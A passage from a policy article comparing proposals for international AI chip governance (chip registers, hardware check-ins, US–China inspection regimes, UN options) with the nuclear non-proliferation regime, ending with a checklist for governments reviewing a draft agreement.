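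Belfield proposes a stricter version, in which an international agency would certify each country's AI regulation and members would not sell large quantities of the best chips to uncertified countries. He expects the agency to begin with American allies and leave China out, but a country that later met the standards could regain access to the chips. Reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a register of the chips.

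Recent American proposals would use the same leverage for other purposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests using chips to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends data-centre partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to stop those countries from overtaking the United States in AI compute. Members of a supplier group would need to put safety ahead of these aims at least sometimes.

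Gomes would build the duties into the chips. The chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size and check in regularly with an overseer. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some functions but not shut down. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, to prevent unauthorised copying. Governments would ease export restrictions for manufacturers whose chips had certified features. Bodies under the African Union, ASEAN (the South-East Asian association) or Mercosur (the South American trade bloc) would check the records, so buyers would not have to trust the US government's interpretation of them.

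This design gives countries without chipmakers the most direct role in verification. It also depends most on hardware limits, which are still unproven against a determined government and missing from older chips. It is hard to see how the rule on approved machines could work for the open models that Gomes wants to keep available, since a downloaded copy could run on an older chip. Governments could also misuse the controls to watch or punish people, so Gomes wants several parties to approve any restriction and civil society groups to have the right to challenge one before an independent body.

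The US–China agreement would cover the most computing power. According to Epoch AI's estimates, about 82 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in those two countries. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would form an executive council, pay for the system and each have a veto. They could invite other countries to join their discussions, but those countries would have no vote unless the United States and China added them to the council.

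Any member could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's order. But the council would have to agree by consensus, so as drafted, either the United States or China could also use its veto to block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against them, and the suspected country cannot vote. Even so, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

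The country with the most AI chips might have to accept the most inspections under an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines a crisis in which the United States has 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. To avoid a war, the United States lets China verify that American development is slow. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States, and China might also receive older models or a share of the economic gains.

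Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their agreement and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could be such a start, though it doesn't limit anyone's AI training.

A UN-centred system would give every country a seat, which answers the exposure argument better than the other designs do. However, the General Assembly cannot bind a developer with the resolutions it passes by majority. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. Gomes cites a 2025 proposal by Robinson in which the United Nations would convene an international AI agency, but the United States and China would negotiate first so that it could open by 2028. Other countries would then join after the two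 had settled the agency's main terms.

### What the nuclear treaty suggests

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the closest precedent for offering technology in return for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the treaty contains the promises and the IAEA checks them. Members may export nuclear material and processing equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. Belfield would apply the same condition to chips.

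The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers down. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested a bomb three years later. A country needs to give only three months' notice to leave, and it keeps the knowledge it gained as a member.

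In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries then began meeting in London to agree on stricter export conditions, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Because they worked outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they could include France, which had not joined it. But countries that had given up nuclear weapons under the treaty had no vote on these new limits to the technology they had expected in return.

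Many developing countries saw the group as a cartel that had changed the terms of the exchange. Their resentment grew in 2008, when the group exempted India from its usual conditions at American urging. This let India take part in civil nuclear trade without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. The nuclear powers' slow progress on disarmament caused more anger. O'Keefe adds that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes for sharing peaceful technology have fallen short. Belfield expects similar complaints about a chip agreement, for example from Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates if they lost access to the best chips.

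The history is good evidence that nearly every country will accept inspections in exchange for technology and security. It is also a warning to any supplier group that plans to change its conditions later without asking the buyers.

Chips differ from uranium in ways that make control both easier and harder. Sastry and colleagues note that each type of equipment the suppliers' group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips also lose their advantage faster than plutonium, which a country can keep for thousands of years. A country that left the agreement with a store of chips would have only about 40 per cent of its former share of world compute after a year. Expulsion could therefore hurt a country soon, even if nobody switched off its installed chips.

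Verification is harder for chips than for nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can detect enriched uranium in dust wiped from a surface, but a chip keeps no physical trace of its past calculations. Copying is an even bigger problem, because someone who copies a model's weights has the finished model, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium. Chip controls can make training harder, but they cannot reverse a leak. Chips also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so cutting off a country's supply could deprive its hospitals and schools of useful services. That gives the country a strong reason to comply, but it also makes a mistaken cutoff more damaging.

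Time may be the greatest difference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has serious gaps, and that AI is advancing too quickly to allow that much time. The paper also cites the chemical weapons inspectorate as an important precedent for checking hardware.

### A checklist for a draft agreement

A government that receives a draft can test it with four questions.

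1. Who can verify compliance? Look for a right to see the inspectors' evidence, not just their conclusions, and check whether a suspected country can stop an inspection. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would receive all the evidence. Other members would need a clause giving them at least the findings about incidents on their own territory.

2. Who can be cut off, and by whom? The draft should name the body that decides, the majority it needs and the standard of proof. It should also make clear whether a penalty stops new deliveries or disables chips already in use. If no combination of members could penalise the United States or China, the other members are accepting a duty that the strongest can ignore.

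3. What do countries that do not build frontier models receive? "Access to the benefits of AI" is too vague to enforce. A better clause would give a quantity and a date, such as a number of computing hours a year, test results in the country's main languages before release, or notice of an incident within 72 hours. The country should keep these benefits if it votes against a supplier.

4. How can a country appeal? It needs a panel that the suppliers do not choose alone, a right to answer the evidence and a deadline. Delay matters more for chips than for most goods, because a country that won its appeal after a year would already have lost much of its share of world compute. Continuing deliveries during the appeal would protect an innocent country but give a guilty one more chips, so the draft could hold the disputed chips in storage and require a decision within a few weeks.
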